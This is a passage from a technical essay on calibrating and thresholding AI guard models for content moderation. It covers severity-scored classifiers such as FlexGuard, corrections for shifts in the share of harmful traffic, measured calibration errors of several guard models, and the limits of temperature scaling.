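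This guarantee is weak when harm is rare. The regret compares the forecaster with one that always reports the overall share of harmful messages, which at c = 0.05 would flag nothing. If 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, flagging nothing gives a total loss of 950, and √T is 1,000. Ignoring constants, the regret bound is about as large as the loss from missing all the harm. Omniprediction is more useful for a harm classifier because it compares the predictor with rules that depend on the message.

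### When enforcement becomes stricter or looser

A platform may allow mild insults one year and ban them the next. Changing an ordinary guard model's threshold won't necessarily adapt it to the new policy, because the model learned how likely a message is to break the old policy rather than how severe the message is. Even a mild message can be certain to break the old policy.

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to score severity from 0 to 100. The scale has five equal bands, from benign to extreme, with a written rubric for each category of harm. By default, strict enforcement flags everything from 20 upward, moderate from 40 and loose from 60. A team with a small labeled sample can tune these thresholds.

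The training has three steps.

1. A large language model scores each training example by the rubric and explains its reasoning. The original safe or unsafe label then limits the score. Safe examples go into the range from 0 to 40 and unsafe ones into the range from 40 to 100, so a raw score of 70 becomes 28 for a safe example and 82 for an unsafe one.
2. An eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, learns to imitate the explanations, categories and scores.
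3. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for naming the right category and for scores close to the target.

Ding and colleagues tested it on 2,000 prompts and 2,000 replies. Human annotators had sorted these into the five bands, starting from a language model's suggestions. Half of the items are benign and the other four bands are equally common, so 50% of items break the strict policy, 37.5% the moderate one and 25% the loose one. The table gives F1 in percent. The binary guards use thresholds tuned separately for each policy, and the first row shows the score of a rule that flags everything.

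| Classifier | Prompts, strict | Prompts, moderate | Prompts, loose | Replies, strict | Replies, moderate | Replies, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| FlexGuard, default thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 |
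| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |

FlexGuard with tuned thresholds beats the three binary guards under every policy. On prompts, its lead over Qwen3Guard is one point under strict enforcement and 11 points under loose enforcement, where the model has to separate serious harm from mild harm. Some of the other gaps are weak evidence that severity scores help, because several binary guards do no better than flagging everything and at least one of their thresholds was a poor choice. The threshold that gave WildGuard 74.6 on replies under the loose policy would have given it at least 56.8 under the moderate one, more than the 54.5 in the table. F1 also tends to fall as violations become rarer, which accounts for part of each guard's decline from strict to loose enforcement.

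A better-controlled comparison uses one base model throughout. The model had an average F1 of 64 on prompts and 65 on replies when it was fine-tuned on plain safe and unsafe labels, with a threshold tuned for each policy. Training it to imitate the rubric scores raised both to 78, and reinforcement learning raised them to 82 and 80. When Ding and colleagues instead trained the model on random scores that were high for unsafe examples and low for safe ones, it did no better on prompts and worse on replies. The gain therefore comes from the information about severity, not from the continuous output.

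The formula for c applies to probabilities, not to severity scores. Suppose a message has a 5% chance of being part of a real attack, with a severity of 90, and is otherwise harmless, with a severity of 10. Its average severity is 14, below even the strict threshold, yet a team that considers a missed attack 100 times as bad as a false flag should stop it. A platform that cares about both the likelihood and the severity of harm needs a separate score for each.

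The other limits are more practical. The tests cover only English. The language model that supplied the training scores agreed with human annotators on the severity band for only 72% of prompts and 65% of replies, even after the adjustment in step 1. A single scale can only be made stricter or looser, so it can't reflect a change like Anthropic's rewritten biology rules.

### When harmful traffic becomes more common

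A new share of harmful traffic changes the probability of harm for every message, even if the messages themselves look the same as before. By the earlier formula, the odds of harm are π/(1 − π) multiplied by f₁/f₀, where f₁ and f₀ are the shares of harmful and harmless messages with the same features. If the share of harmful traffic moves from π to π′ and f₁ and f₀ stay the same, only the first factor changes. The new odds are therefore

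p′/(1 − p′) = [p/(1 − p)] · K, where K = [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Suppose harmful traffic rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. K is then 5.02, and the scores change as follows.

| Old score | 0.001 | 0.0104 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected score | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.093 | 0.21 | 0.83 |

A team with c = 0.05 can correct every score or, equivalently, lower its threshold on the old score from 0.05 to 0.0104. A message with an old score of 0.02 was previously allowed and should now be flagged. A team with a false-positive budget doesn't need the correction, because its false-positive rate depends only on f₀.

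The team can estimate the new share without labeling anything if it knows its error rates. The share of messages it flags is π′·TPR + (1 − π′)·FPR, so

π′ = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

At the strict setting from the first section, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the flagged share would rise from 0.13% to 0.45%. The formula then gives 0.5%.

With a classifier that outputs only yes or no, the team can make this estimate but not the correction. It can work out that about 89% of its flags are now correct, up from 62%, and that the average risk among unflagged messages has risen from about 0.02% to 0.1%. But it can't tell which unflagged messages now have a risk above 5%, so it can only keep the old decisions, flag everything or flag nothing.

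*Safety-Flag* shows that the best choice among models with fixed verdicts can depend on how much content is harmful. Suppose a miss is as bad as a false flag, so that models can be compared by error rate. When 50% of content is harmful, Qwen2.5-32B misclassifies 14% of items and OLMo-2-7B misclassifies 32%. When 5% is harmful, OLMo does better, misclassifying 12% against Qwen's 18%, because it rarely flags anything. A team that can't move a threshold would therefore have to change models when its traffic changes. Even then, both models do worse at 5% than flagging nothing, which would misclassify only 5% of items.

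Threshold-targeted scores are in between. The correction moves the team's threshold on the old score from 0.05 to 0.0104. At the new threshold, the beta-shaped loss with α = 2 and β = 38 has about a fifth of the weight per unit of log odds that it has at 0.05. With α = 10 and β = 190, it has less than a thousandth. A narrower peak therefore gives the team less reason to trust the score at the new threshold.

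The base rate also matters when a guard model moves from a benchmark to live traffic. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, which estimates f₁/f₀ by comparing how probable a text would be if it were unsafe with how probable it would be if it were safe. Turning that ratio into a probability of harm requires a value for π. The default is 0.5, though Lek, Mălan and colleagues note that the real share of unsafe items is often unknown. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a score of 0.99 from a model perfectly calibrated for π = 0.5 means a 9% risk, and a team with c = 0.05 should set its threshold at about 0.98.

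### When the content itself changes

The correction fails if f₁ or f₀ changes. Suppose the rise from 0.1% to 0.5% comes entirely from a new type of attack that the classifier scores at 0.001. The correction raises that score to only 0.005, so all the new attacks still go through. It also raises older messages from 0.02 to 0.093, although their risk has not gone up, so the team starts to flag them and gets more false flags.

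A change in the mix of users can also break calibration. Suppose a service gets equal numbers of messages in two languages, and that among messages with a score of 0.05, 2% are harmful in one language and 8% in the other. The score is calibrated overall. If the second language grows to 90% of traffic, 7.4% of messages with that score are harmful. A score calibrated within each language wouldn't have this problem, which is a second reason to want multicalibration. But the guarantee is weaker for small groups. In Gopalan and colleagues' theorem, the tolerance for a subgroup is divided by its share of traffic, so it is at least 100 times as loose for a language that makes up 1% of messages.

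Weng and colleagues used expected calibration error (ECE) to measure how well calibration carries over to a new dataset. ECE sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. When they chose a wording and a calibration curve on one set of images, the average ECE was 4.2% on new images from the same set but 13.3% on a second dataset. The base rate can't explain the increase, since 40% of the training images and 43% of the second dataset were unsafe. On the second dataset, the calibrated scores had an average log loss of 0.680, hardly better than the 0.685 of a constant score equal to the training base rate. The calibrated average of 15 wordings did better there, with an ECE of 9.7% and a log loss of 0.651.

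Thresholds are no safer than probabilities here, since those set for 5% false positives produced 16% to 17% on the second dataset.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provided the first broad measurement of calibration in guard models, testing nine of them on 12 public benchmarks. Most of the models it examined closely assigned at least 90% confidence to the majority of their verdicts, far more often than their accuracy justified. Calibration also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's calibration error on prompts was 4.4% on one benchmark and 33.8% on another. On prompts written to get around safeguards, its F1 was 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

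Later guards have done better in some tests, as the next table shows. The test sets differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Measured by | Classifier | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Best of six guards on prompts (WildGuard) | 14.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Best of nine guards on replies (MD-Judge) | 11.4% |
| *Safety-Flag* | Four guards, average on benchmarks they hadn't trained on | 13% |
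| *Safety-Flag* | Six general-purpose models, average | 20.5% |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen3Guard | 13.8% |
| Lek and colleagues | LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% |
| Na | ResponseGuard | 4.3% |

Training for other goals can also improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to give paraphrases of a text similar scores, which cut the calibration error of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40% on one benchmark but still left it between 23% and 29%.

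These averages can hide the errors that matter at a low threshold. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest calibration errors among the general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag*, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of harmful items. Most benchmarks also contain a far higher proportion of harmful items than live traffic, so a small calibration error on one doesn't mean that one in 20 live messages scored 0.05 is harmful.

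### What temperature scaling can and cannot change

Temperature scaling is the usual remedy for overconfidence. It divides the log odds of each score by a single temperature, T, chosen to minimize log loss on labeled data. A T above 1 pulls all scores toward 0.5. With T = 2.7, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.85.

Temperature scaling works well when the data used to fit the temperature matches the data being scored. The six general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag* needed temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Fitting the temperature on half of the items cut the calibration error on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6. For ResponseGuard, Na reports that calibration error fell from 4.3% to 1.5%.

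A fitted T helps much less on other data. Liu and colleagues fitted T on one small benchmark and applied it to all the others. WildGuard's average error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's error on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It gives the guard an empty message and corrects for any bias in the resulting verdict. This cut Llama Guard 2's error on prompts from 22.9% to 20.0% but raised WildGuard's to 24.1%.

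Temperature scaling never changes which of two messages scores higher, so it can't repair a ranking error or separate the tied scores of a guard that reasons before it answers. It also doesn't help a team decide which items to send to reviewers. In *Safety-Flag*, sending the least confident half of the items to reviewers cut the error rate on the rest from 17% to 8% for Gemma-2-9B but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B, and temperature scaling would not change either result.

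Scaling doesn't change verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 either, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, but it does change verdicts at other thresholds. If T is 2.7, a calibrated score of 0.05 corresponds to a raw score of 0.00035, so a team that applied c = 0.05 to the raw scores would let through many messages that it should flag. A team with one threshold could get the same decisions by moving its threshold on the raw score, but scaling corrects the scores for every team at once.

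A single temperature can't account for a new base rate, which adds a constant to the log odds instead of dividing them. The two corrections combine into

z/T + ln[π′/(1 − π′)] − ln[π/(1 − π)].

Suppose half of the items used to fit T = 2.7 were harmful, but only 0.1% of live traffic is. The right raw threshold for c = 0.05 is then 0.99998, whereas it would be 0.00035 if live traffic had the same share of harmful items as the fitting data. Few teams would guess either number, so choosing the threshold on real traffic is safer than deriving it from a benchmark.

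### Fresh thresholds, retraining or two scores

Setting a new threshold on fresh traffic takes the least work of the remedies. It corrects for a new base rate and for scores that have become uniformly too high or too low. A team with a false-positive budget needs only recent harmless messages. A team with a cost ratio needs to estimate the share of messages near its threshold that are harmful. At c = 0.05, estimating that share with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 1,900 labels if the team samples only messages near the threshold. A random sample of traffic would need far more, because few messages score in that range.

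A classifier needs retraining when it ranks messages wrongly, as with a new type of attack, or when the policy changes what counts as harm. Retraining takes time and new labels, so until the new model is ready, a team can lower its threshold and accept more false flags, much as Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a broad block on biology.

A team can also keep two scores by training one output layer with log loss and another, on the same network, with a loss that peaks at c. This would add little computation because both layers use the same features. The team would use the targeted layer for routine decisions and the calibrated one for other teams' thresholds, other stages of a cascade, and corrections for a new base rate. This arrangement appears to be untested on harmful content, and it adds a second score to maintain and recalibrate, so it makes sense only if the targeted layer is measurably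 better at c. The team can check this on each fresh labeled sample by comparing the two layers' errors, weighted by severity, and use the calibrated score for everything once the targeted layer no longer does better.
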